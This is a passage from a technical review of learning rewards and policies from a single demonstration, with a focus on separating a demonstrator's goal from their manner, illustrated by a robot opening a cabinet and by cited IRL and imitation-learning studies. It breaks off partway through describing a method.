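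Suppose the cabinet video has two candidate goals, equally likely beforehand. Goal A is to hold the gripper out at the wide part of the arc, and goal B is to have the door open. In this invented example, the demonstration scores 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so without Z_g the evidence favours A by exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1. Z_g should be larger for A, because the gripper passes through open air on the way to almost anything, while random movements seldom open a door. If log Z is 1.8 for A and 0.5 for B, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 1.0, and the evidence favours B by exp(0.8), or 2.2 to 1. Dividing by Z_g removes the credit A would get from the demonstration whatever the demonstrator wanted.

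Wantlin and colleagues prove that the forward-backward representation (FB), which lacks this correction, can infer the opposite of the demonstrator's goal. FB, a method by Touati and Ollivier, infers a reward from how often the demonstrator visits each state. The counterexample amounts to two rooms. In the first, the demonstrator can stay put or try a door that lets it through half the time, and there is no way back. It always tries the door, but with a discount factor γ of 0.5, it still spends two thirds of its discounted time in the first room. FB therefore gives that room the higher reward, and an agent trained on this reward never tries the door. The same mistake happens for any γ below 2/3.

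Before it sees any demonstration, the agent practises by repeatedly picking a state from a part of the environment it has rarely visited and trying to reach it. This practice lasts between 20 million and 600 million time steps, depending on the task. A separate network trains on these attempts to work out which goal the agent was pursuing, so nobody has to calculate Z_g in practice. A state that lies on the way to many goals turns up in attempts at all of them, so the network learns to treat it as weak evidence for any one. Given a demonstration, the network outputs a goal and the policy heads for it, with no further training.

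The version of the network that worked best processes each state-action pair separately and multiplies the results. Changing the order of the factors does not change the product, so the inferred goal cannot depend on the order of the demonstrator's actions.

#### How well goal inference worked

The main tests used simulated bodies, including a two-jointed arm reaching for a point (Reacher), an arm pushing an object to a target (Pusher) and a four-legged walker heading for a position (Ant). Wantlin and colleagues trained an expert for each environment, recorded it going to 2,000 different goals, and gave CIRL one recording at a time. They measured the share of the expert's reward that the imitator earned. CIRL's share could come close to 100 per cent on Reacher. CIRL beat FB in every environment, and it also beat a simple method that copies the action from the most similar demonstrated state.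 That method earned less than 20 per cent in the more complex environments.

These are good results for inferring goals, but the experts suited the method. They came from the same family of algorithms and each was heading for a single goal, so the central assumption held by construction. Wantlin and colleagues did not test whether CIRL would ignore a limp or a detour in an expert's behavior. They also trained each type of policy from one random seed, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain.

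Giving the policy the true goal instead of making it infer one raised the score on Pusher enough to account for most of the shortfall. On Ant, most of the shortfall came from the difference between the goals the agent had practised and those in the test. Pusher is the closest of these tasks to the cabinet, because the arm's movement is separate from the object's position. A goal may be harder to infer when the demonstration mostly records the arm, but one environment isn't enough to settle that.

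How much manner CIRL can drop depends on what counts as a goal state. The Ant's state has 29 numbers, covering the positions and speeds of its joints, but in the main tests its goal has only two, a position on the ground, so the gait cannot be part of the goal. In the general formulation, however, any full state can be a goal. For the cabinet, this would include the arm's joint angles as it comes to rest, so if the demonstrator finished with a twisted wrist, the learner would have to as well. The reward would lose the arc and keep the final posture. To remove the posture too, an engineer has to specify that only the door matters, which is a large part of what the demonstration was supposed to convey.

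### Rewarding only how the object moves

Robotics researchers often design the reward by hand to score the object and ignore the body that moves it. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration*, train a robot hand with 16 joints from a single video of a person's hand. They choose the form of the reward in advance and take the details from the video, rather than inferring the reward. They note that inferring a reward from human videos typically takes about 100 demonstrations.

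Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, starts with a phone scan of the object and its surroundings, from which they build a simulation. A camera that records depth as well as colour films the person, and existing software estimates the object's position and orientation in every frame. The reward at time t of training is

r(t) = exp(−α · d(t))

where α sets how sharply the reward falls with distance. To get d, the software takes three points fixed to the object, measures how far each one is from where it was at the same moment of the video, and adds up the distances. The person's hand doesn't appear in the formula.

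The only information they keep about the hand is its pose ten frames before the object starts to move. They count the object as moving once its speed exceeds five centimetres a second. Software converts this pose into a similar one for the robot hand, and training episodes start close to it. The robot is then free to do whatever moves the object correctly.

The trained policies were tested on a real robot, with ten attempts at each of seven tasks involving a snack box, a pitcher and a plate. They beat a direct replay of the person's hand movements by 67 per cent, a replay adjusted to the object's starting position by 55 per cent, and behavioural cloning on 30 demonstrations generated from the original one by 68 per cent. All three comparison methods depend on noisy estimates of the person's hand throughout the task, so part of the gap comes from poor hand tracking rather than from copying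 the person's manner.

Only part of the person's technique transferred in the hardest task, which was to move a plate, lying flat on a table and too wide to grasp, into a dish rack. The person tilted the plate up against a wall, lifting it with the ring finger and little finger before taking hold. The robot, whose hand is much larger, also tilted the plate against the wall, but it used its fingers differently. It lifted with its ring finger and then gripped the plate between its middle and index fingers.

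Lum and colleagues also tried, in simulation, a reward that used only the plate's final position, the closest they come to a reward for the goal alone. It failed because the hand kept trying to move the plate straight to the rack, couldn't pick it up, and never discovered how to use the wall, which meant earning low reward for a long time. A reward that followed a smooth line from the starting position to the final one failed in the same way. With widely spaced waypoints from the video, the hand learned the task, but slowly and with jerky movements, and the plate's full path worked best.

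A reward for the final position adequately describes the goal, and a learner with unlimited time could presumably have satisfied it. The object's path was included to make the task learnable. But once the path is in the reward, the robot has to follow it, including any detours. The robot also has to keep to the person's pace, because the formula compares the object with the video moment by moment, unlike ORCA's ordered frame matching. If the person waved the pitcher about before pouring, the robot would earn more reward by waving it too.

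For the cabinet, this would do little harm. A sliding door can only move along its track, so a reward for the door's motion could keep only the demonstrator's timing, not the gripper's arc. However, Lum and colleagues worked only with single rigid objects, and they say that jointed objects would need changes to the tracking and simulation.

The demonstrator's manner can also affect the policy without being part of the reward. On the plate task, small differences in the starting pose led to very different strategies, and training never produced a successful one when the palm started above the plate. The person's way of approaching the plate therefore affected the final policy even though the reward didn't include it. By contrast, adding a reward for following the person's fingertips slowed training and brought no substantial improvement. These comparisons come from one task, with three training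 runs for each version.

### Demonstrators who do the task differently

The methods so far exclude manner from the reward. Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, instead try to recognise the task in a video where the human performs it quite differently from the robot. People move faster than robots, use both hands, and sometimes do two things at once. Their method, RHyME, trains a policy that takes a video as input, without a learned reward. It is relevant here because it tests whether a learner can identify the task from a performance whose manner it cannot copy.

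RHyME needs a large collection of robot recordings and a separate collection of short human clips that aren't matched to the recordings. The software cuts each robot recording into short pieces and uses optimal transport to find the human clip closest to each piece. It then joins these clips into an imaginary human video of the robot's task. The policy learns to produce the robot's actions from either the robot's own video or the imaginary human one.

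Kedia and colleagues built three simulated sets of demonstrations, in which the demonstrator is progressively less like the robot. In the easiest set, a sphere replaces the image of the robot. In the next, the demonstrator lifts and carries objects that the robot drags. In the hardest, the demonstrator does two tasks at once. Their method, RHyME, completed 53 per cent of the demonstrated tasks in the hardest set, while XSkill, an earlier method that relies on individual images of human and robot looking alike, completed 1 per cent.

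On a real robot arm, with new combinations of familiar tasks, RHyME attempted 83 per cent of the tasks shown and completed 67 per cent, while XSkill attempted 50 per cent and completed 33 per cent. These figures are uncertain because they come from only ten videos. One of the tasks was operating a light switch, which people and the robot do in visibly different ways. XSkill never tried it in response to a human video, while RHyME completed it nine times out of ten on the new combinations.

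Optimal transport can identify the task in RHyME even though the distance it measures also depends on manner, because RHyME only has to find which clip is closest. A lifted kettle and a dragged kettle can be far apart, and the match is still correct as long as a lifted kettle and a light switch are further apart. A reward based on the same distance pushes the agent to make it as small as possible. Every remaining difference in manner lowers that reward, which draws the agent towards the demonstrator's path.

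The human's manner cannot carry over into the robot's movements, because the policy learned every action from the robot recordings. But the policy does keep the robot's own manner, along with the habits of whoever controlled it. RHyME needed 580 robot recordings in simulation and 40 on the real arm, and each task in the new video already had to appear in both collections. So the single demonstration only selects among tasks the robot can already do, which is useful but falls far short of learning an unfamiliar goal from one demonstration.

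More recent work has tried to do without such a collection. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, start from one demonstration in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand. They discard the exact trajectory and keep a list of *environmental constraints*, features of the surroundings that can guide a movement, such as a hinge, a rail or a flat surface. To open a drawer, the robot finds the handle with its camera and pulls until the drawer stops, letting the rails guide its arm. It doesn't need a record of how the demonstrator approached the handle or how far the original drawer opened.

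Li and Brock report over 90 per cent success on seven real-world, multi-stage tasks, including door locks and a coffee machine. People also corrected the robot when it failed on an unfamiliar variation, so it did not learn from the demonstration alone. Like RHyME, the method produces a policy directly, without a reward.

### Tasks in which the manner is the point

The main objection to this approach is that for some tasks the manner is the goal, so a learner that keeps only the end result fails to learn the task. A dance, for example, has no final state worth reaching on its own, and a waiter carrying a full tray may have to keep it level all the way.

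Wantlin and colleagues run into this problem when the Ant has to jump. The last frame shows it back on the ground, so taking that frame as the goal would miss the jump. They therefore expand the possible goals from positions on the ground to combinations of three-dimensional position and velocity, which lets CIRL infer that the Ant was aiming for a certain height or speed. CIRL's imitators came closer to the experts' reward than FB's did, on both jumping and running forward. These experts had trained on ordinary rewards, not on goals, so the test is fairer than the earlier ones. The larger set of goals required 600 million steps of practice, compared with 30 million for goals on the ground.

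Expanding the set of possible goals can also let the learned goal include more of the demonstrator's manner. If goals include velocity, the learner may infer that an Ant that happened to run fast was supposed to, because the method cannot distinguish intended speed from incidental speed. An engineer includes velocity for a running task, where speed is known to matter, and omits it when only the destination counts.

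Adding subgoals has a similar effect. An engineer could require the tray to be level at ten points along the route and leave the robot free to move as it liked in between. With more points the robot has less freedom, and with one for every frame it copies the tray's whole path. In principle, some number in between is just enough to define the task. The plate experiment suggests that a robot may need more than that to *learn* the task, since the final position alone was enough to define success and the robot made no progress with it.

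A constraint such as "never tilt it by more than five degrees" seems better suited to the tray, because it preserves the part of the manner that matters and leaves the route and speed open. But someone has to supply the constraint or the learner has to infer it, and inferring it from one demonstration is difficult even when the constraint is physical. Li and Brock point out that a single trajectory can fit several kinds of constraint. For example, a short pull could come from either a rail or a wide hinge. Their robot identifies the constraint by replaying the demonstration with small exploratory movements and sensing which ones meet resistance.

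A robot can discover the limits set by rails and hinges by pushing against them, but it can't discover limits that exist only because the demonstrator cares about them. A tray doesn't resist tilting, and the air around the cabinet doesn't stop the gripper from taking a straighter path.

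## The view that one demonstration cannot tell goal from manner

The cabinet video shows how the gripper moved and that the door opened, but not which of the two the demonstrator cared about. It could have been made by someone who wanted only an open door, or by someone who enjoys wide swings and didn't care about the door. On the sceptical view, no method can distinguish between these two people from one video alone. Any method that seems to do so relies on its designers' prior assumptions, such as which features to measure or which goals to allow.

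Everyone agrees that many rewards fit the same behaviour, but they disagree about how much this matters, because some of the ambiguity is harmless, some disappears with more recordings, and the rest would remain however many times the demonstrator repeated the task.

### The rewards that fit one behaviour

Take a demonstrator who behaves optimally, and suppose we know what this person does in every state. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out every reward that fits, using a result from earlier work:

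r(s,a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] + A(s,a)

Here V can assign any number to each state s, and E[V(s′)] is the average of those numbers over the states that action a can lead to. A(s,a) is 0 for actions the demonstrator takes and 0 or negative for all others. Every such choice of V and A produces a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal.

In the earlier stiff-arm example, γ is 0.9, the demonstrator swings wide, and a straight reach leaves the arm where it started. The table lists three of the rewards that fit this demonstration.

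| V at the start, wide point and open door | A for the straight reach | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 everywhere |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 for reaching straight, nothing for the door |
| 0.81, 0.9, 1 | −0.081 | 1 for the open door, 0 for everything else |

The zero reward fits because every behaviour is optimal under it. The reward in the middle row depends only on manner, and the one in the last row depends only on the goal. If a learner assumes only that the demonstrator is optimal, it has no basis for choosing between them.

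The zero reward is the easiest to exclude. Under the maximum-entropy model it predicts random movement, so a series of purposeful movements is evidence against it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) exclude it differently, by assuming that an optimal demonstrator takes every equally good action some of the time. Under a zero reward all actions are equally good, so such a demonstrator would not keep swinging the same way.

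The V terms in the formula are a case of *potential shaping*, the extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to remove. Over a whole trajectory, nearly all the added terms cancel, because each state's number comes in when the arm arrives and goes out again when it leaves. Skalse and colleagues give the remainder:

Ĝ(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

G(τ) and Ĝ(τ) are the trajectory's total discounted reward before and after shaping, and s₀ is its starting state. Shaping subtracts the same amount from every trajectory with the same start, so it can't change whether a wide swing scores higher than a straight reach. Shaping alone therefore never causes confusion between manner and goal. The shaped reward led to the wrong behavior in the flexible arm earlier only because its stored scores were based on the stiff arm's movements.

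The rewards that fit the demonstration can also differ in states the demonstrator never entered. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal, the only constraint on the reward in those states is that entering them must not become more attractive than what the demonstrator did. A reward for the cabinet task could therefore include a large bonus for knocking over a pot on the counter, as long as it also included a large enough penalty for the first move towards the pot. An arm that started where the demonstrator did would leave the pot alone. An arm that started right beside the pot would not need to make the penalised move, so it would knock the pot over.

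### What unlimited recordings would settle

Skalse and colleagues ask how much of this ambiguity would remain if the learner had unlimited recordings and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The answer depends on that model. If the demonstrator is optimal, the recordings show which actions are best in the states they cover, but not how much better those actions are than the alternatives.

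A noisy demonstrator, who chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones, reveals more than one who always chooses the best action. The worse an action is, the less often it appears, so its frequency shows the size of the preference. Even if the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is, it can't determine shaping or the rewards for movements that are impossible from the demonstrator's starting point. When an action's outcome depends on chance, the learner also can't tell how the reward divides among the possible next states, only its average. It can still tell whether the demonstrator values a wide swing more than a straight reach, and by how much.

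The theorems therefore show that behaviour can separate goal from manner, given the right model and enough recordings. This counts against the strongest form of scepticism, which holds that it never can. But Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations seldom fit either model perfectly and that real data sets may be small. A single demonstration leaves at least as much ambiguity as an unlimited supply, so their results give only a minimum for that ambiguity.

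In the original environment, the ambiguity that remains after unlimited recordings is harmless, because a policy that is best under the learned reward is also best under the true one. In a new environment, it can matter. When the flexible arm reaches straight, it goes from the start to the open door in one step, which the stiff arm could not do. If the reward can depend on the next state, it can give that step any value, and no recording of the stiff arm can rule any value out. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different results in the new environment, the learned reward for that action can be anything. The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply to Fu and colleagues' state-only rewards.

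### One arc, ten arcs and a mixture

An invented example shows how little one demonstration settles even when the model of the demonstrator is correct. It uses the same four trajectories as the earlier toy version of the cabinet. Let g be 1 if the door is open and a be 1 if there is an arc, with 0 otherwise. The reward is w_g·g + w_a·a, and the maximum-entropy model gives

P(τ) = exp(w_g·g + w_a·a) / [(1 + exp(w_g)) · (1 + exp(w_a))]

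The denominator splits into one factor for each weight, so the learner can fit the two weights separately. Under the model, the door opens with probability sigmoid(w_g) and an arc occurs with probability sigmoid(w_a), where sigmoid(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)).

In the earlier version both weights rose indefinitely. This time the learner has a unit Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, which makes large weights unlikely before any recording. The single demonstration opens the door with an arc. For each weight, the learner looks for the value that maximises log sigmoid(w) − w²/2, and setting the slope to zero gives

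w = 1 − sigmoid(w)

The solution is about 0.40, since sigmoid(0.40) is about 0.60. The demonstration contains the door and the arc once each, so both have the same equation and get the same weight.

If k of n demonstrations have the feature, the condition becomes w = k − n · sigmoid(w). The table compares one demonstration with two sets of ten.

| Demonstrations | Goal weight | Arc weight | Reward: open, with arc | Reward: open, straight | Reward: shut, with arc |
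|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, which opens the door with an arc | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten that open the door, five with an arc | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Ten that open the door, all with an arc | 1.63 | 1.63 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

After one demonstration in which an expert opens a door with a wide arc, the learned reward scores opening the door with a straight reach the same as making the arc and leaving the door shut. Ten demonstrations that all include the arc don't break this tie; they only strengthen the evidence for both features. If five of the ten are straight openings, the arc drops out of the reward, because under the model a demonstrator who doesn't care about arcs would still make them half the time. Researchers study recordings from several experts partly because variation among demonstrations separates the goal from the manner.

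The weight of 0.40 is also only a best guess. Under the same prior, after one demonstration, there is about a 68 per cent probability that the demonstrator values the arc at all (that its weight is above zero), and the same probability for the open door.

The tie breaks if few movements open the door. If only one in a hundred does, whether arched or straight, the single demonstration gives opening the door a weight of 0.97 and leaves the arc at 0.40. A straight movement that opens the door then gets a higher reward than an arched one that doesn't. But a wrist twirl that occurred in one in a hundred movements would also get a weight of 0.97.

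### Errors and habits learned as values

These calculations depend on an assumption about how the demonstrator turns a reward into movement. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues the reward, including skill, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and must infer both R and p from it.

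Even if an observer knows the demonstrator's policy π perfectly, every possible reward is compatible with it, so more recordings would not solve the problem. There is a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, and pairing that planner with any reward therefore produces π.

For the ten arched demonstrations, with the same prior as before, the weight the learner infers for the arc, and so for manner, depends entirely on the planner it assumes.

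| Assumption about the demonstrator | Arc weight |
|---|---|
| Swings wide more often the more the arc is worth | 1.63 |
| Swings wide from habit, whatever the arc is worth | 0 |
| Swings wide more often the less the arc is worth | −1.63 |

Another thousand arched recordings would not help the learner choose between these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann add that watching the person in many different environments may not help either, though doing so can resolve much of the ambiguity when the demonstrator is optimal.

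#### Why simplicity doesn't help

The last assumption in the table seems perverse, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, here a planner together with a reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

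- a planner that always returns π, with the zero reward;
- a planner that takes whichever action earns most at once, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for any other;
- a planner that takes whichever action earns *least* at once, with the negative of that reward.

They argue that any planner and reward that fit the policy π must contain enough information to produce it, because running the planner on the reward produces π. A program that already has π needs only a few more lines to build any of the three pairs, so each pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation.

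Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a demonstrator who wants the cabinet open from one who wants it shut but reliably does the opposite of what would keep it shut.

The absurd explanation that matters most for manner is the one that gives a reward of 1 for each action the person takes, because it turns every error into a value. If the demonstrator misjudged the distance and corrected halfway, the misjudged movement gets as much reward as the pull on the handle. Methods that assume people are noisily rational, such as the maximum-entropy model, avoid this extreme, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that systematic errors still cause these methods to infer the wrong reward. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social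 security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A learner that treated those buyers as noisily rational would have to infer that the number affects how much a person likes chocolate.

#### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann prove less than their paper's title suggests. They show that simplicity fails to exclude the absurd explanations, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is noticeably more complex, so that a preference for simplicity would reject it. They support the conjecture by pointing out that a sensible explanation has to quantify every human bias, and that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, about what counts as irrational. The results also depend on the programming language, since a language that encoded the sensible explanation as a single character would make it the shortest of all. They therefore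 restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the learner "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People regularly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data. They see promise in an attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to fit systematic errors.

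An engineer could also reply that a robot can start with prior knowledge, since everyone knows what cabinet doors are for. In the worked example, the engineer could encode this knowledge as a narrower prior on the arc's weight. Reducing the prior's variance from 1 to 0.1 lowers the arc's weight after one demonstration from 0.40 to 0.05 and leaves the door's at 0.40. This is a sensible solution, but it is consistent with the sceptical view, because the engineer, rather than the demonstration, separated goal from manner. The same prior would also suppress the arc's weight even if the demonstrator had swung wide on purpose to avoid the pot.

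The argument also matters less if the learner trusts the demonstrator's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for any policy, some possible reward makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst outcome. But this applies when the demonstrator may be hopeless at getting what they want. If the demonstrator is good at the task, copying the behaviour in the same kitchen works well, whatever the reward is. Two recent lines of work assume a competent demonstrator.

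### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli accept that the demonstrator's reward is unknowable and ask which policy to use in a new environment, given only the demonstrations. They consider it too optimistic to pick any one reward that fits the demonstrations, and say that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. They prefer the policy with the smallest average shortfall over the rewards that fit.

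A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so its average total over many reward functions equals its total under the average of those functions. The learner can therefore compute the average reward function, called the *centroid*, and train on it like an ordinary reward.

The set of rewards that fit is infinitely large, so an average needs limits. The obvious choice is to allow only rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this gives some policies more weight than others before the learner has seen any demonstration. Instead they limit how much a state can be worth and how much worse than the best action any other can be. For an optimal demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, every policy then has equal weight, and after rescaling the centroid is

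r̄(s,a) = 1 if the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and 0 if the demonstrator visits s but takes another action.

In states that the recordings do not cover, their algorithm gives every action the same middling reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann list this same reward among their absurd explanations. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, a reward that Fu and colleagues had found to transfer badly. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge their objection, but argue that without further assumptions this reward is justified because it minimises the average error.

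They also prove that, in the original environment, any policy that is best under the centroid is also best under the true reward if the learner's model of the demonstrator is right. The centroid for an optimal demonstrator is unusually well suited to a single demonstration because it depends only on which states the demonstrator visits and the actions taken there. One sufficiently long recording contains all of this when actions have predictable results and the starting point is fixed.

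But in a new environment, the centroid preserves manner. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the stiff arm's demonstrator rests once the door is open, so resting earns 1 at every later step. The flexible arm then gets a total of 10 by swinging wide, since each of its actions matches the demonstrator's. It gets 9 by reaching straight, because its first action earns nothing. So it swings wide, even though its elbow no longer makes this necessary.

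Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. On a 10-by-10 grid, their expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. They then reversed the controls, so that the command for right moved the agent left, and trained on the centroid. The resulting policy resembled one designed to match the expert's states and actions as closely as possible. They describe it as trying to "re-play" the demonstrated actions. So far the method works only where a table can list every state, which excludes a real robot arm.

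### Acting well without learning the reward

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, learn a good policy directly instead of trying to find the reward. Their main case is a language model that learns to answer questions from an expert's answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach or wording, and the expert shows only one. They note that the theory also covers tasks with many steps if actions have predictable results. The whole sequence of actions then counts as one answer. For the cabinet, the question is the layout of the kitchen and the answer is the arm's entire movement.

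They assume that the true reward is on a known, finite list of candidates. They assume nothing about how a demonstrator who is always correct chooses among the correct answers, so any habit or style is allowed.

One of their examples has two candidates. The first accepts only answer 0, the second accepts both 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always gives 0. If 0 means opening the door with an arc and 1 means using a straight reach, this is the same problem as in the cabinet video. A learner cannot tell from any number of recordings whether a straight reach is acceptable, but it is right in either case if it always uses the arc.

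The usual training method, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail here. Both candidate rewards fit the recordings perfectly, so in a new kitchen the learner may follow the permissive one and reach straight, which is a mistake if the strict one is the true reward.

Joshi and colleagues avoid this with a voting method. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and for each new question the learner:

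1. gives the answer that candidates with the greatest total weight accept;
2. sees the demonstrator's answer, but doesn't find out whether its own was correct;
3. removes every candidate that rejects the demonstrator's answer;
4. doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the learner's answer.

Doubling makes the learner give more weight to candidates it has failed to satisfy. The learner's answer had the most support, so doubling never adds more weight than removal takes away, and the total never grows. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward. After M mistakes that weight is 2 to the power M, which can't exceed the starting total, the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long it continues.

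For questions drawn at random, they turn this into a guarantee about new ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the m demonstrations are all optimal, then with probability 1 − δ the learned policy falls short of the best possible average reward by at most

[16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)] / m

where |R| is the number of candidates. The bound grows slowly with the length of the list and doesn't depend on how many correct answers a question has. But it gives no assurance after one demonstration. With only two candidates and 95 per cent confidence, taking natural logarithms, it stays above 1, the largest possible shortfall, until there are 56 demonstrations.

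The result is theoretical. A straightforward implementation has to store a weight for every candidate, and if the candidates are all the settings of a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the network's size. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version to future work.

Whether the learner keeps the expert's manner depends on the list of candidate rewards. If every candidate accepts any way of opening the door, the learner is free to reach straight. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. The learner then succeeds without any demonstrations, but if there are infinitely many possible questions, no number of demonstrations would let it reproduce the expert's habits.

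If one candidate on the list accepts only wide arcs, and every demonstration contains a wide arc, the demonstrations never rule that candidate out. The learner then keeps swinging wide as a precaution, without ever inferring that the arc matters. It could reach straight only if someone removed that candidate, and a recording of a wide swing gives no grounds for doing so.

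## The view that manner should be learned as a reward of its own

A recording of a wide swing may give no grounds for dropping the swing, but sometimes the swing is what an engineer wants to keep. An animator may need a character to cross a room warily, and it is easy to write a reward for crossing the room but hard to write one for wariness. On this view, manner is useful information, and the learner should hold it in a separate reward that an engineer can strengthen, weaken or attach to another task:

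total reward = task reward + w · manner reward

In the earlier flexible-arm example, the reward for an open door came to 0.90 for a straight reach and 0.81 for a wide swing, which takes one more step. Suppose a manner reward with weight w gives 1 for the swing and 0 for the straight reach. The arm then reaches straight if w is below 0.09 and swings wide if w is above it, so the engineer can choose the manner by setting w.

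In most methods of this kind, a person specifies the goal term, and the demonstrations supply only the manner term.

### Styles of driving, walking and dodging

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng tested their feature-matching algorithm on driving styles. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned each style from its one recording. The car moved at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than the traffic, so the driver could only choose a lane or leave the road. The algorithm used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for its distance from the nearest car in its lane. A "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, a "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible, and another stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

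They report that the learned policy reproduced the style every time, but they judged this by watching, and they had picked each policy by hand from those that 30 rounds of the algorithm produced. The learned weights are more informative. The middle-lane driver and a driver who drove along the right shoulder and swerved back onto the road to hit cars each spent 6 per cent of the time in collision. Collisions had the largest reported weight for the swerving driver, but for the middle-lane driver their weight was about 1 per cent of the weight on the middle lane. A car that stays in that lane at that speed hits others anyway, so the preference for the lane is enough to explain the collisions.

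A single demonstration can therefore sometimes separate what a driver wants from its side effects. But two minutes of driving contain many encounters with traffic, while the cabinet video contains one swing. Abbeel and Ng also warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

None of these five rewards has a separate task term. For the nasty driver, hitting cars is both the goal and the manner. Abbeel and Ng, with other colleagues, later supplied the goal separately. They demonstrated driving through one car park in three styles (nice, sloppy and "don't mind reverse") and learned weights for curvature, smoothness, distance from obstacles and alignment with the car park's main directions. They then gave the planner a map of a different car park, a starting point and a destination. As in the taxi study, the destination was given, so the weights only had to describe manner.

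Liu, Hertzmann and Popović (2005), in *Learning Physics-based Motion Style with Nonlinear Inverse Optimization*, needed even less data: one short motion-capture sequence for each style. They assume that people move with as little muscular effort as possible while meeting certain constraints C, such as where each foot lands. The effort E(X; θ) of a motion X depends on style parameters θ. These cover the springiness of the joints and the shoes, and how strongly the person prefers to use some joints over others. The learner looks for a θ that satisfies

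recorded motion = the X with the lowest E(X; θ) among all motions that meet C

An animator can then keep θ and change C, for example to predict how the same person would walk with a large briefcase. In a preliminary test, the model correctly predicted the overall features of a new motion that Liu, Hertzmann and Popović had also recorded.

This is good evidence that manner can carry over from one recording to a new task. But the separation of goal from manner is built into the model, which treats footholds as constraints and nearly everything else as style. The parameters also combine the person's body with their preferences. Someone who hardly bends one knee may have a stiff joint or may prefer to use other joints, and a short walk may not show which. The model keeps joint stiffness constant within a motion, so it treats a person's walk and run as two different styles.

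Lee and Popović (2010), in *Learning Behavior Styles with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied larger choices, such as how a character gets round an obstacle. Their characters move by joining short clips from a library, and a learned reward determines which clip comes next. They adapted Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to return a single policy. The original can return a random mixture of policies whose features match the expert's only on average. They point out that such a mixture is useless for manner, because choosing at random between standing still and running does not look like walking.

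They ran three experiments, each with three styles.

| Experiment | Styles | Data for each style | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a direction | Walking, walking backwards, running | Five recordings of five steps | The style, with a library of 500 mixed clips |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | Normal, playful, watchful | Three examples | The style, on all nine test maps |
| Avoiding bombs in a corridor | Relaxed, scared, procrastinating | About a minute of play by a person | The style, with new bomb sequences and on a map with a collapsing floor |

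The last result is the most impressive because the task changed as well as the scene. The playful character jumped over obstacles, and the watchful one kept watching the nearest one. Blending the weights of two styles produced styles in between. However, Lee and Popović judged the results by eye and called them satisfactory.

People also contributed much besides the examples. Lee and Popović gave the learner seven or eight features in each experiment, and when it failed to reproduce an example, they added a feature for whatever was missing. With too few examples, the character behaved unexpectedly in new situations, so a designer had to supply corrected examples at the points where it failed.

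### Splitting the reward into task and strategy

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, try to make the learner find the division itself. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), learns from people who do the same task in different ways. It needs a label on each demonstration that names the *strategy*, which is their term for a manner. The reward behind strategy i is

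Rᵢ(s,a) = T(s,a) + αᵢ · Sᵢ(s,a)

where T is a task reward that all the demonstrators share, Sᵢ is a reward for strategy i alone, and the engineer sets αᵢ. A separate neural network represents each reward. Chen and colleagues assume that every demonstrator puts the task before the strategy.

Training goes through the strategies in turn and repeats four steps for each:

1. The current policy for strategy i performs the task several times.
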